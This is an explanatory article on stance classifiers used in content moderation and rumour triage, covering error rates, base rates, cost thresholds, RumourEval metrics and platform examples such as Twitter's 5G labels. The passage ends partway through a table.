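# Stance classifiers in content moderation and misinformation triage: errors, their costs and human review

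## What a stance classifier does and what its errors cost

A stance classifier is a computer model that labels whether a text is for a given target, against it or neither. The target can be a person, a group, a policy or a claim. Researchers use stance labels to measure public opinion and study rumours. Some have also proposed using them for content moderation, in which a platform decides which posts to remove, hide or mark with a warning.

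Stance classifiers are useful in content moderation and misinformation triage because they can distinguish a post that spreads a false claim from one that repeats the claim to correct it. The two posts share most of their words, so software that matches only words or topics will treat them alike. If the stance label is wrong, either an author gets a warning for a claim they rejected, or readers see a false claim without a warning.

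### Stance, sentiment, toxicity and truth

*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) defines stance detection as determining from a text whether its author is in favour of, against or neutral towards a target. Whoever runs the classifier picks the target in advance, and the text need not mention it. In one of the paper's examples, the target is Donald Trump and the tweet is "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup". The tweet does not name Trump, but a reader can infer that its author is probably against him. Stance is implicit when the reader has to infer it because the text does not state it or does not name the target. Implicit stance is common. In the paper's collection of 4,163 tweets, about 67% of those on the legalisation of abortion did not contain "abortion", "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

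Stance is easy to confuse with sentiment, toxicity and truth. An invented post reads, "Thrilled my idiot brother has stopped telling everyone the flu shot gives you flu." Its stance is against the false claim that the flu vaccine gives people flu. Its sentiment, the emotional tone of the wording, is mostly positive because the author is thrilled. A toxicity model, which scores how rude or abusive a text is, would probably give the post a raised score for "idiot". Truth is a property of the claim, which is false whether people repeat it or reject it. The stance label also depends on how the operator words the target. If the target is "flu vaccination", the same post most likely counts as in favour.

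Mohammad and colleagues tested how well sentiment alone predicts stance. They started from the correct, human-assigned sentiment of every tweet and, for each target, used the mapping from sentiment to stance that scored best. This reached an F-score of 57.2 out of 100, which combines the share of a system's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Always guessing the most common label for each target scored 65.2, and their own classifier, trained on stance labels, scored 70.3. Classifiers also did much worse when a tweet's opinion concerned somebody other than the target, as in the Jeb Bush example, with one version's score falling from 75.0 to 43.0.

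Toxicity is also a poor substitute for stance. According to *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024), moderation systems built on toxicity scores have difficulty telling a racial slight from a post by someone describing one they suffered, and they often penalise the users they are supposed to protect. That evidence concerns toxicity models, but a stance classifier would have to make a similar distinction.

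*A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (Hardalov, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to use stance in checking claims. In the first, the stance of the evidence towards a claim serves directly as the verdict. If sentences from Wikipedia refute the claim, for example, the system marks it as refuted. In the second, stance is one of several inputs to a fact-checking system. The first approach makes sense only when the evidence is reliable. The stance of an ordinary post shows its author's position on a claim, so even a large number of supporting posts does not establish that the claim is true.

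### Label sets and prompts

Two label sets are common. Work on opinions uses favor, against and none. "None" covers both a neutral author and a text that gives no clue, and Mohammad and colleagues merged these after their annotators marked fewer than 1% of tweets as truly neutral. Work on rumours uses support, deny, query and comment. As Hardalov and colleagues set out, "support" and "deny" refer to the truth of the rumour, a "query" asks for more evidence, and a "comment" adds nothing clear about whether the rumour is true. This set suits replies, which later stages of a rumour-checking system can combine to estimate whether the rumour is true.

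People do not always agree on the right label. At least eight annotators labelled each tweet in the 2016 collection, and on average 73.1% of them chose the most common label. The researchers then removed the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% agreed, which raised the average to 81.85%. Scores on the remaining tweets are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier handles posts that people find hard to interpret, which a moderation system cannot exclude.

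A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text to follow written instructions, can assign stance labels without special training. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) used a prompt of a few sentences. They told the model that it was a stance classifier, asked for the stance of a "focus text" towards a target, allowed it to use earlier conversation only to interpret that text, and defined the three labels. They then gave it the target and the post and required it to answer with one label. For the flu post, the correct answer would be "against".

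Definitions of stance differ on how to label a text that only repeats someone else's view. The 2026 prompt by Li and colleagues counts a text that "merely reports information" as neutral. The 2016 instructions that Mohammad and colleagues gave their annotators count a tweet as supportive even if it only repeats somebody else's favourable view, in a news story, a quotation or a retweet. If a newspaper posts a politician's false statement as a bare quotation, the post supports the claim under the 2016 instructions but is neutral under the 2026 prompt. Both labels are correct by their own definitions, but whether the newspaper gets a warning depends on which definition the moderation system uses.

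Current models do reasonably well on single English texts. On VAST, a test set of 3,006 text–target pairs, GPT-5.6 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off had an average F-score of 78.1 over the three labels (favor, against and neutral). Jev, a cheaper model built to choose from fixed options, scored 77.9. The recorded cost of the whole test was 7 cents for Jev and $3.90 for GPT-5.6. On 2,584 Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 scored 73.6 and Jev 58.4. Jev confused favor and against 373 times on these conversations, while GPT-5.6 did so only 35 times. GPT-5.6's other 620 errors were all between one of those labels and neutral. Such errors are a problem for moderation because whether a post is flagged often depends on whether it endorses a claim or only discusses it.

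Adding context to the prompt does not reliably improve stance classification. In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) added usernames, biographies, other tweets by the same user and machine-written background to prompts for four language models. A short description of the target raised the average F-score on the 2016 tweets by 5.1 points, but adding the user's other tweets to a prompt that already had ten worked examples lowered it by 5.2 points. The models had trouble telling which context was useful. Using a biography also raises a question of principle, because the label becomes partly a judgement of the person.

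### From a label to a decision

A moderation system that uses stance first finds posts about a particular claim, usually one that fact-checkers have already judged false. The classifier then labels each post's stance towards the claim. If a post is labelled as endorsing the claim, the platform attaches a warning, removes the post, makes it less visible, places it in a ranked queue for fact-checkers, or sends it to a human reviewer.

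Paudel, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Contextual Soft Moderation on Social Media through Contrastive Textual Deviation*, added the labelling stage to an existing research system for soft moderation, which means adding a warning or context to a post instead of removing it. They wanted to reduce contextual false positives, which are flagged posts that discuss a false claim but reject it. Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, list policy enforcement among the uses of stance detection, but the systems they describe under that heading are research models. It is much less clear how far large platforms rely on an explicit stance label.

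A wrong label does different harm at each exit.

| Exit | Post wrongly labelled as endorsing the claim | Endorsement missed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Readers see a warning on a correction and may trust its author less | The claim circulates without context |
| Removal or reduced visibility | The author loses an acceptable post or its audience, and readers lose the correction | The claim stays up at full reach |
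| Ranking for fact-checkers (triage) | Checkers spend time on a post that needs none while others wait | The claim sinks in the queue and spreads unchecked |
| Human review | A reviewer spends time on it and may repeat the error | No reviewer sees the post |

The errors in the last row limit what human review can do. A reviewer can reverse a wrong flag, but a missed post never reaches the reviewer unless somebody reports it. The search stage also loses posts. If the software fails to recognise a reworded version of the claim, the classifier never receives the post, and the classifier's test scores do not reflect the loss.

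*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a team at Facebook, describes a bullying-detection system whose predictions are used both to remove the most obvious cases automatically and to select others for human review. That system judges rule violations, not stance, but a stance score could be used in the same two ways.

### Error measures and base rates

To count errors, it helps to reduce the labels to a single decision. The system flags a post if the classifier labels it as endorsing the claim, and otherwise leaves it alone. A false positive is then an acceptable post that the system flags, and a false negative is an endorsing post that it does not flag. Several rates follow, and they differ in what they divide by:

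- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the system flags.
- The false negative rate is the share of endorsing posts that it misses. The rest, the share it catches, is recall.
- The false detection rate is the share of flagged posts that the system flagged wrongly. The rest, the share of correct flags, is precision.
- The base rate is the share of all examined posts that really endorse the claim.

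The false positive rate and the false detection rate have similar names but can differ greatly. The table shows how a hypothetical classifier with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 8% would perform on two sets of 100,000 posts about a false claim. The sets differ only in how many posts endorse the claim.

| | 80% endorse | 10% endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing posts | 80,000 | 10,000 |
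| Correct flags | 73,600 | 9,200 |
| Missed endorsements | 6,400 | 800 |
| Acceptable posts | 20,000 | 90,000 |
| Wrong flags | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| All flags | 75,600 | 18,200 |
| False detection rate | 2.6% | 49% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. The right-hand column has far more acceptable posts for it to flag wrongly, so half of the authors it flags did not endorse the claim. If the base rate is b, this classifier's false detection rate is 0.10 × (1 − b) / (0.10 × (1 − b) + 0.92 × b). Most flags are wrong once b drops below about 9.8%, and more than nine in ten are wrong at 1%.

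A score from a research test set therefore does not carry over to a platform unless the mix of posts is similar, and often it is not. Mohammad and colleagues drew equal numbers of tweets from favourable, hostile and ambiguous hashtags, up to a limit for each target, so that every label would be well represented. Beck and colleagues sampled German tweets about Covid-19 measures evenly over time, and 80% of their collection took no position, with 10% in favour and 9% against. Those tweets concern policies, not false claims, but they show how rare a given stance can be even among posts on the right topic. Base rates also change as a story develops. When a correction goes viral, the share of posts endorsing the original claim may fall within hours, which raises the false detection rate even though the software has not changed.

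A platform's reported error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that the company wrongly removed less than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram, and that about one in 10 of its removals was wrong. Both can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. The first figure is the risk to an ordinary post, and the second is the chance that a removed post was taken down by mistake. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures cover most kinds of enforcement, by software and by people, and don't measure the accuracy of stance labels separately.

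Precision is fairly easy to estimate. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company has people re-examine a sample of the content it acted on and counts how much of it broke the rules. Meta acknowledges that these reviewers also make mistakes, and it may use a second reviewer and a third to break ties.

Missed posts are harder to count, because someone has to look for them among everything the system left up. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives one in 1,000 as a typical share of missed violations. With simple random sampling, estimating a share that small with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes roughly 100,000 labelled posts. A platform can therefore know much more precisely how often its flags are wrong than how much it misses.

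### When a flag is worth its cost

Whether a given rate of wrong flags is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, c_FN the cost of a false negative, and p the probability that a particular post endorses the claim. If the system flags the post, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it leaves the post alone, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

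(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives the same threshold, following Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which covers decisions where different errors carry different penalties. If the two errors have equal costs, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong flag costs four times as much as a miss, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and the system should not flag a post that is 75% likely to endorse the claim.

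Under the four-to-one ratio, each wrong flag in the table above counts as four units of harm and each miss as one. If 10% of posts endorse the claim, the classifier's 9,000 wrong flags and 800 misses add up to 36,800 units. Switching it off would leave 10,000 endorsements unflagged, or 10,000 units, so on these assumptions the classifier does more harm than good. If 80% of posts endorse the claim, the classifier is worth using, because its errors add up to 14,400 units, compared with 80,000 without it. An operator in the first situation could raise the threshold, which would reduce wrong flags but increase misses.

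The rule works only if p is a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies. For example, about 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 should endorse the claim. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that when a calibrated score is the only information available, applying the cost threshold to it minimises the expected loss. But many models are overconfident. If only 60% of the posts that a model scores at 0.8 endorse the claim, a threshold of 0.8 produces flags that the stated costs do not justify. A prompted language model may return only a label, with no probability. Li and colleagues used the labels without filtering them by confidence. Whether the confidence of such models can be trusted is a separate problem, and it matters most when a system uses confidence to decide which cases people review.

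A change in the base rate can also spoil a good classifier's calibration. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues explain in *Classifier Calibration* (2021) how to adjust for it. Suppose developers calibrate a model on data in which half the posts endorse the claim, and a platform then runs it where only 10% do. If endorsing and acceptable posts otherwise look the same as before, a post that scores 0.8 has about a 31% probability of endorsing the claim. To apply the same four-to-one cost ratio, the platform would have to raise the cut-off on the model's original score to about 0.97.

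A platform has to judge how bad each kind of error is, because data cannot settle it, and the people affected would disagree. Bakalar and colleagues discuss this for spam filtering, where a false positive mainly harms the person who published the post and a false negative mainly harms the people who see it. Publishers would therefore want almost nothing filtered, while readers would want a stricter system. If a platform decides that a wrong flag is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold comes out at 0.91, but no measurement can show that ten is the right number. The same conflict arises when a platform flags false claims. A doctor whose correction is wrongly flagged as misinformation bears most of the harm from that error, while a reader who acts on an unflagged medical falsehood is harmed by the miss. The platform also has its own interests, which include keeping users' trust, limiting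 the cost of human review and avoiding public criticism when a false claim spreads.

The ratio also need not be the same everywhere. Wrongly removing a post usually harms its author more than wrongly moving it up a fact-checker's queue, so removal calls for a higher threshold. Missing a false claim about a dangerous home remedy does more harm than missing one about a film star, so health claims like this call for a lower threshold. Bakalar and colleagues also infer the costs implied by a system's decisions. With calibrated scores, a threshold of t implies that a wrong flag is t / (1 − t) times as costly as a miss. A platform that has never discussed these costs but flags every post scoring above 0.5 is still weighting the two errors equally.

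## Judging rumours by the replies they attract

Many moderation systems start from a claim that fact-checkers have already judged false. During breaking news, fact-checkers have often not yet judged the claims, so researchers have tried using the public's replies instead. If many replies dispute a post, it may be false, or at least worth checking early. A stance classifier labels the replies, so its mistakes affect how the original post is assessed.

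### From a post to a verdict

Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, define a rumour as circulating information that nobody has yet verified when people post it. It may turn out to be true or false, or nobody may ever settle it. Their design for a rumour classification system has four stages:

1. Rumour detection finds posts that contain unverified information.
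2. Rumour tracking collects other posts about the same rumour.
3. Stance classification labels each of those posts as supporting, denying, querying or commenting on the rumour.
4. Veracity classification predicts whether the rumour is true.

A system can skip detection for a long-standing rumour, such as the claim that Barack Obama is Muslim, because its operator already knows what to look for. Breaking news requires all four stages, and each new event brings names and vocabulary that were not in the training data.

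Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) explain in *All-in-one* that each stage in early systems passed its output to the next. They proposed training the stages together instead, because an early mistake in a chain reaches every later stage. *RAAR* (2026) describes a detection error in which a model classified a joke as a rumour. The joke said that Vladimir Putin had died after falling off a weasel that was riding a woodpecker, and it included the phrase "heard it from a good source", which the model probably took literally.

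An invented example shows what a mistake in stance classification can do. Someone falsely posts that the bridge on Mill Street has collapsed, and five people reply.

| Reply | Correct label | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| "My cousin just saw it go down." | support | support |
| "I'm standing on it. It's fine." | deny | deny |
| "Yes, completely gone. I must have floated across five minutes ago." | deny | support |
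| "Has anyone got a photo?" | query | query |
| "Hope everyone gets home safely." | comment | comment |

Suppose the system compares the number of supporting and denying replies. With the correct labels, denials outnumber supporting replies two to one, and the system predicts that the rumour is false. But the classifier misses the sarcasm in the third reply and labels it as support, which reverses the count and changes the prediction to "true". This error shifts the balance by two, because it removes a denial and adds a supporting reply. If the classifier had labelled the sarcastic reply a comment, the result would have been a tie.

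Weighting the votes by real data does not remove the problem. *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) lists 302 supporting and 110 denying posts about true rumours in a standard research collection, and 102 supporting and 88 denying posts about false ones. Based on those figures, a supporting reply multiplies the odds that a rumour is true by 1.365, and a denial multiplies them by 0.576. If the bridge rumour starts at even odds and the replies count as independent evidence, the correct labels give it a 31% chance of being true. The misread reply raises that to 52%.

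### What the crowd's stance reveals

The same counts show that false rumours in this collection attracted slightly more support than denial. Findings from other studies vary on how well crowds spot falsehoods. Zubiaga and colleagues cite research on the 2010 earthquake in Chile that found that equal numbers of tweets supported and debunked false rumours. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, supporting tweets outnumbered the others by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1 for three false rumours. Across nine breaking news events, people tended to support unverified rumours at first and move towards the truth later, when a warning is less useful.

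Dungs, Aker and colleagues (2018), in *Can Rumour Stance Alone Predict Veracity?*, tested how far the replies could go without any other information. They used 173 rumours about five events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Sydney café siege. Their system ignored the words of the tweets and used only the order of the stance labels. It relied on hidden Markov models, which treat a visible sequence (here, support, deny, query and comment) as the product of hidden states that change over time. The researchers trained one model on true rumours and another on false ones. For a new sequence of labels ε, the system chose whichever of the two models, λ_true or λ_false, made the sequence more probable:

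C(ε) = argmax P(ε | λ_c), where c is true or false.

A second version also used the time at which each reply appeared. The researchers trained on four events and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each event had been the test set. With human stance labels, the F-score for recognising true rumours was 0.756 using stance alone and 0.804 using stance and times. A more conventional system, which used features of the tweets and their authors, scored 0.553. Adding the percentage of replies with each stance raised that score only to 0.557, so the order of the replies seems to carry information that the percentages don't.

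A practical system would have to label the replies automatically. When Dungs and colleagues replaced the human labels with those of a stance classifier, the F-scores fell only slightly. But the number of rumours each version got wrong, which can be calculated from the published precision and recall, is less reassuring.

| Input | F-score | False rumours called true (of 92) | True rumours called false (of 81) |
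|---|---|---|---|
| Stance, human labels | 0.756 | 21 | 19 |
| Stance and times, human labels | 0.804 | 35 | 3 |
| Stance, automatic labels | 0.738 | 42 | 9 |
| Stance and times, automatic labels | 0.794 | 39 | 2 |

In the version that used stance alone, automatic labels doubled the number of false rumours the system accepted. The F-score barely changed because the system also recognised more of the true ones. A classifier that overlooks denials would produce this pattern, but Dungs and colleagues did not test that explanation. They expected the classifier to do worse on new rumours, because such systems usually lose accuracy on unfamiliar data.

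The system was also weak early on. With only the first ten tweets, it scored 0.658 using stance alone and 0.642 using stance and tweet times, while calling every rumour true would have scored 0.638.

### RumourEval and the missing denials

RumourEval was a shared task, a competition in which research teams tested their systems on the same data. *SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017) describes the first edition. The training data contained 297 Twitter threads about eight events, with 4,519 tweets. The test data had 28 more threads, with 1,080 tweets, including threads on new rumours that Hillary Clinton had pneumonia and that the YouTuber Marina Joyce had been kidnapped. Teams could classify the stance of each tweet, predict whether each rumour was true, or do both.

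The stance task was hard for people as well. Annotators agreed on 62.2% of replies. Some replies only make sense in context. In a thread about the Sydney siege, one user asked whether a flag really belonged to the Islamic State group, and another answered "no she can't cos it's actually not". The second user agreed that the poster couldn't confirm the story, but denied the rumour.

Eight teams entered the stance task. The winner, Turing, labelled 78.4% of the tweets correctly. That was only about four percentage points better than labelling every tweet a comment, and Turing missed all 71 denials in the test data. One runner-up found 3% of the denials and another found 1%. None of the five teams that predicted veracity beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer, which scored 0.571. The best two scored 0.536.

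Accuracy hid the missing denials because denials are rare. Scarton, Silva and Bontcheva (2020), in *Measuring What Counts*, give the shares of each label in the two editions' data:

| Label | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 18% | 14% |
| Deny | 7% | 7% |
| Query | 8% | 7% |
| Comment | 66% | 72% |

The threads in the study by Dungs and colleagues had a median of 18 tweets. If 7% of tweets are denials, a thread of that length contains one or two, so misclassifying a single denial can remove most of the evidence against a rumour.

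*RumourEval 2019* (Gorrell, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2018) proposed a larger second edition that included threads from Reddit. The organisers also replaced accuracy with macro-F1, the plain average of the F-scores for the four labels. Macro-F1 was a better measure, but a system could still get a respectable score while rarely predicting one of the labels. The winner, BLCU NLP, scored 0.619. The 2019 edition was the last, according to *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* (2024).

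### Weighting the labels by importance

Scarton and colleagues argued that a good measure should reflect what the labels are for. Support and denial help establish whether a rumour is true, while comments add little. One measure they proposed is the geometric mean of recall, which multiplies the recall for the four labels and takes the fourth root. A system that misses every denial scores zero, however well it does on the other labels. Seven of the 13 systems from 2019 that they compared scored zero.

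Their other main proposal, weighted F2, also lets the evaluator decide how much each label counts. For each label, it first combines precision P and recall R:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

This gives recall more influence than precision, so a missed denial lowers the score more than an invented one. The next step adds up the four results using fixed weights:

wF2 = 0.40 × F2(support) + 0.40 × F2(deny) + 0.15 × F2(query) + 0.05 × F2(comment)

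A system that labelled everything in the 2017 test a comment would have an accuracy of 74.2%. Its precision for comments would be 0.742 and its recall 1, giving an F2 of 0.935 for that label and zero for the others. Its weighted score would be 0.05 × 0.935, or 0.047.

The new measures changed the order of the systems in both years.

| Year and system | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Geometric mean of recall | Weighted F2 |
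|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017: Turing | 0.784 | 0.434 | 0.000 | 0.230 |
| 2017: ECNU | 0.778 | 0.467 | 0.214 | 0.263 |
| 2017: NileTMRG | 0.709 | 0.452 | 0.363 | 0.296 |
| 2019: BLCU NLP | 0.841 | 0.619 | 0.571 | 0.500 |
| 2019: BUT-FIT | 0.852 | 0.607 | 0.519 | 0.441 |
| 2019: eventAI | 0.735 | 0.578 | 0.726 | 0.602 |

Turing fell from first to seventh of eight on weighted F2, and NileTMRG rose from fifth to first. In 2019, eventAI rose from third on the official measure to first on weighted F2. It mislabelled so many comments that its accuracy was lower than the 80.8% a system could get by labelling everything a comment.

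The ranking depends on weights that Scarton and colleagues chose by hand. They also tried two sets of weights that competitors had based on how common each label was. Both sets ranked the DFKI DKT system first in 2017, although it recognised only 6% of supporting replies. The researchers took this as a reason to choose weights according to what the labels will be used for. That seems right, but a platform may use them for a different purpose. Labelling every tweet a denial scores 0.107 on weighted F2, more than twice the score for labelling every tweet a comment. Favouring denials suits someone searching for false rumours, but would be a poor guide for a platform that automatically demotes disputed posts.

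### Results with language models

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem on the original data. Pangtey, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion-aware Dual Cross-Attentive Neural Network with Label Fusion for Stance Detection*, trained a system that reached 86.5% accuracy on a cleaned version of the 2019 data, but its macro-F1 was only 0.515. In the same comparison, BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 84.6% accuracy with an average recall of exactly 25%, the result a system gets by always answering "comment". The new system was therefore less than two points more accurate than one that always gives that answer. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, much larger general-purpose models, had macro-F1 scores of 0.383 and 0.245.

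*SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open language models on the 2019 competition. Their weighted F2 scores ranged from 0.318 to 0.336, far below eventAI's 0.602 in 2019. A smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 0.503. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that models trained for the task classified Reddit replies to misinformation better than language models without such training.

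Results look better on newer collections. Li, Vasilakes and colleagues also assembled 7,516 replies in nine languages, and one of the small models, Gemma 2, had an F-score of 0.719 for English replies that rejected a claim. But such replies made up 36% of the English set, compared with 7% in RumourEval. If the model's precision and recall were both 0.72 and its error rates stayed the same on data with 7% denials, its precision would fall to about 26%, so roughly three out of four replies it labelled as denials would not be denials.

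*TruthStance* (Ameen, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could tell whether a comment on Truth Social supported, opposed or took no clear position on the post or comment it answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 83.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.783, when given instructions to reason step by step and some worked examples. Results depended heavily on the prompt. OpenAI's o3 had a macro-F1 of 0.671 with instructions to reason but only 0.326 with examples alone, while a much simpler trained classifier reached 0.674. About 22% of the comments in this test opposed what they answered, so it too was easier than RumourEval in that respect.

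The improvement since 2019 is therefore hard to express as one number. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better. On the Chinese conversations that Li, Ning and colleagues used, most of GPT-5.6's errors involved "neutral" rather than confusing "favor" with "against". If the same holds for rumours, a strong model will seldom label a denial as support but may label it as a "comment".

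Some systems don't use replies at all. *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025) found that language models shown only the first post matched or beat earlier methods of early detection on several datasets. Such systems don't have to wait for replies, but they miss any information that witnesses might add.

Other researchers still rely on replies. *Effective and Efficient Rumor Assertion Over Large-Scale Social Networks (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a system that labels old comments with a small ready-made model, then records whether each user was right. Users count as right if they supported a true story, or if they opposed or questioned a false one. If the model repeatedly mistakes someone's sarcastic denials for support, the system will record a reliable debunker as usually wrong.

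### Disbelief comments at Facebook

Facebook has used replies in a similar way to help choose posts for fact-checkers. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) lists the signals the company then used in the United States. They included comments with phrases suggesting that readers did not believe a post, reports from users, and whether the page sharing the post had often spread false news. A model combined these signals to predict whether fact-checkers would rate the post false, and Facebook used its predictions to help decide which posts to send them. The company did not call this stance classification, and looking for phrases may be much cruder than judging what a comment means.

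In *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster*, Silverman (2019), a product manager at Facebook, announced a pilot that added people between the model and the fact-checkers. Silverman again named comments expressing disbelief as a signal. If the model flagged a post as possibly false, contract workers looked for other sources that supported or contradicted the post's main claim. Fact-checkers could see the workers' findings when deciding what to review.

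After that pilot, Meta kept comments that express disbelief as one of its signals. *How fact-checking works*, updated in April 2025, lists them among the signals in use outside the United States. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, records that on 7 January 2025 the company announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The replacement, in which users write and rate notes on posts, may later replace fact-checkers in other countries too. Meta's *Community Notes* page lists 16 Latin American countries where testing has begun.

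Meta's descriptions include no error rate for the disbelief signal, but outside research suggests that it is weak. *Modeling and Measuring Expressed (Dis)belief in (Mis)information* used a trained classifier to measure reactions to claims on social media and found disbelief in 12% of comments on true claims and 15% of comments on false ones. Under a post with 100 comments, the difference averages three comments, about as much as the number would typically vary by chance. Belief was a slightly better guide, appearing in 26% of comments on true claims and 20% of comments on false ones. In 2018, Facebook product manager Antonia Woodford said, "There are no clean signals about false news", and the company combined several signals for that reason.

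In a separate experiment, Facebook moved comments containing the word "fake" to the top of some discussions. That's Nonsense's *Facebook tried to combat fake news with bizarre experiment* suggests that the results were disappointing. The experiment showed the limits of relying on keywords, since "This is fake" and "Stop calling this fake, I was there" contain the same word but take opposite stances.

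### True reports demoted, false ones left to spread

Misclassified replies can keep people from seeing a true report in time. Suppose a resident posts that a chemical plant is on fire, and neighbours answer "Unbelievable!" and "No way, I can see it from my kitchen". A system that mistakes these replies for disbelief will raise the post's misinformation score. Meta says it may temporarily show posts lower in the feed if its technology predicts that they are misinformation, before anyone reviews them. A fact-checker who rates the report true can end the restriction, but people near the fire may have needed the report hours earlier. The same harm can occur when the software classifies every reply correctly but the crowd is wrong, or when people dispute a report because they dislike its author.

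The opposite mistake leaves a false rumour to spread. If the system labels sarcastic denials as support or as comments, the score stays low and the post may never reach a fact-checker's queue, though fact-checkers can still find it themselves and users can report it. The score also depends on the audience. Ameen and colleagues estimated that 72% of direct replies to Truth Social posts that made an argument supported the post and 12% opposed it. A false rumour that suits such an audience may attract few denials for any classifier to find.

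A classifier that labels more replies as denials will catch more false rumours, but it will also cast doubt on more true reports. These mistakes matter most where the platform demotes posts before anyone reviews them.

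## Warning labels on posts about false claims

Once fact-checkers have judged a claim false, a platform can search for posts that repeat it and add a warning to them, without having to guess from the replies whether the claim is true. Twitter did this in 2020 without checking whether each post supported the claim, and researchers have since tried to use a stance classifier to prevent the resulting mistakes.

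### Twitter's 5G labels

In May 2020, Twitter (now X) began labelling tweets that promoted the false theory that 5G mobile networks cause Covid-19. The theory had apparently prompted some people to set fire to mobile phone masts. Twitter had said the labels would add context to tweets that might confuse people but carried a less severe risk of harm. Each label read "Get the facts about COVID-19" and linked to a page debunking the theory.

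Software applied the labels before anyone had reviewed the tweets. CNET's *More harm than good?* (2020) reports that it labelled tweets that refuted the theory that 5G causes coronavirus, linked to news reports about the theory from Reuters and the BBC, or shared Twitter's own page, "No, 5G isn't causing coronavirus". It did not label a tweet in which an actress with more than 260,000 followers linked 5G to cancer and viruses.

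On 26 June, users noticed the label on tweets that had nothing to do with the theory. Paudel and colleagues report that the words "5G" and "oxygen" triggered the label, but The Week's headline was *Twitter is now flagging the use of 'oxygen' and 'frequency'*. Gizmodo (2020) quotes a joke about using 5G to stream Oxygen, a television channel, and another about a scuba diver whose breathing frequency used up too much oxygen. The scuba joke does not mention 5G, so more than one pair of words probably triggered the label. A technology writer who criticised moderation by algorithm also got the label, on a tweet that mentioned 5G and used the phrase "suck the oxygen out".

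Twitter stopped labelling such tweets later that day and then apologised. A spokesperson said that the company had preferred to label too many tweets to reduce harm, so it in effect treated a missed falsehood as worse than a wrong label. Leskin (2020) reported in *Twitter has apologized for slapping a COVID-19 label on tweets about 5G* that the mistaken labels were still visible the following Monday.

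The labels on tweets sharing Twitter's debunking page were contextual false positives, because those tweets rejected the claim. The label on the scuba joke was a topical false positive, because the joke had nothing to do with the claim. More specific keywords can remove topical false positives but do little about contextual ones. Twitter's filter was not a stance classifier and appears to have matched keywords, so its mistakes are the kind that a stance classifier would have to prevent.

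### Searching for one claim at a time

Paudel, Blackburn and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBRETTA*, tried to reduce topical false positives by searching for specific claims instead of broad topics. They cite research on TikTok finding that 37% of videos with a Covid-19 label were false positives, and attribute such errors to broad rules, such as labelling every video that uses a certain hashtag.

The Lambretta system starts with posts that moderators have already decided to label. Its developers used 2,244 tweets that Twitter had labelled around the 2020 US presidential election. Software split the tweets into separate statements and kept those that made a checkable claim, which left 900 claims.

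The next step is to choose search words for each claim. For a claim that signature checks in Clark County failed 89% of the time, YAKE, an existing keyword tool, chose "signature" and "match", which would return much of the wider debate about signatures on postal votes. For a claim about tens of thousands of votes that arrived too late on election day, it chose "ten", "thousand", "vote" and "8", which would miss many relevant tweets.

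Lambretta searches with many groups of two to five words from the claim and measures, among other things, how many tweets each search returns and how similar they are to one another and to the claim. A ranking model uses these measurements to pick the best group. To train it, the researchers found good keywords for a set of claims by hand, checking 20 search results at a time and adding or removing words. For a false claim about dead people voting in Michigan, Lambretta would pick "michigan", "dead" and "ballot" and retrieve every tweet containing all three.

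In a collection of about four million tweets related to alleged election fraud, Lambretta retrieved 101,353. Twitter had labelled only about 4% of them. Its labelling was also inconsistent. Of 17,241 pairs of nearly identical tweets in which at least one tweet had a label, only 3,857 had labels on both.

One of the researchers read 1,500 of the retrieved tweets and judged 59 irrelevant, a false detection rate of 3.93% if only topical errors count. In a separate test on 60 claims, the search found 8,748 of 10,776 relevant tweets and missed 18.8%. The true share of missed tweets is probably higher, because the researchers collected the 10,776 tweets with hand-picked keywords, which left out tweets that expressed a claim in other words.

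The researcher also sorted the 1,500 tweets by what they did with the claim. A tweet could belong to more than one category.

| What the tweet did | Tweets | Share that Twitter had labelled |
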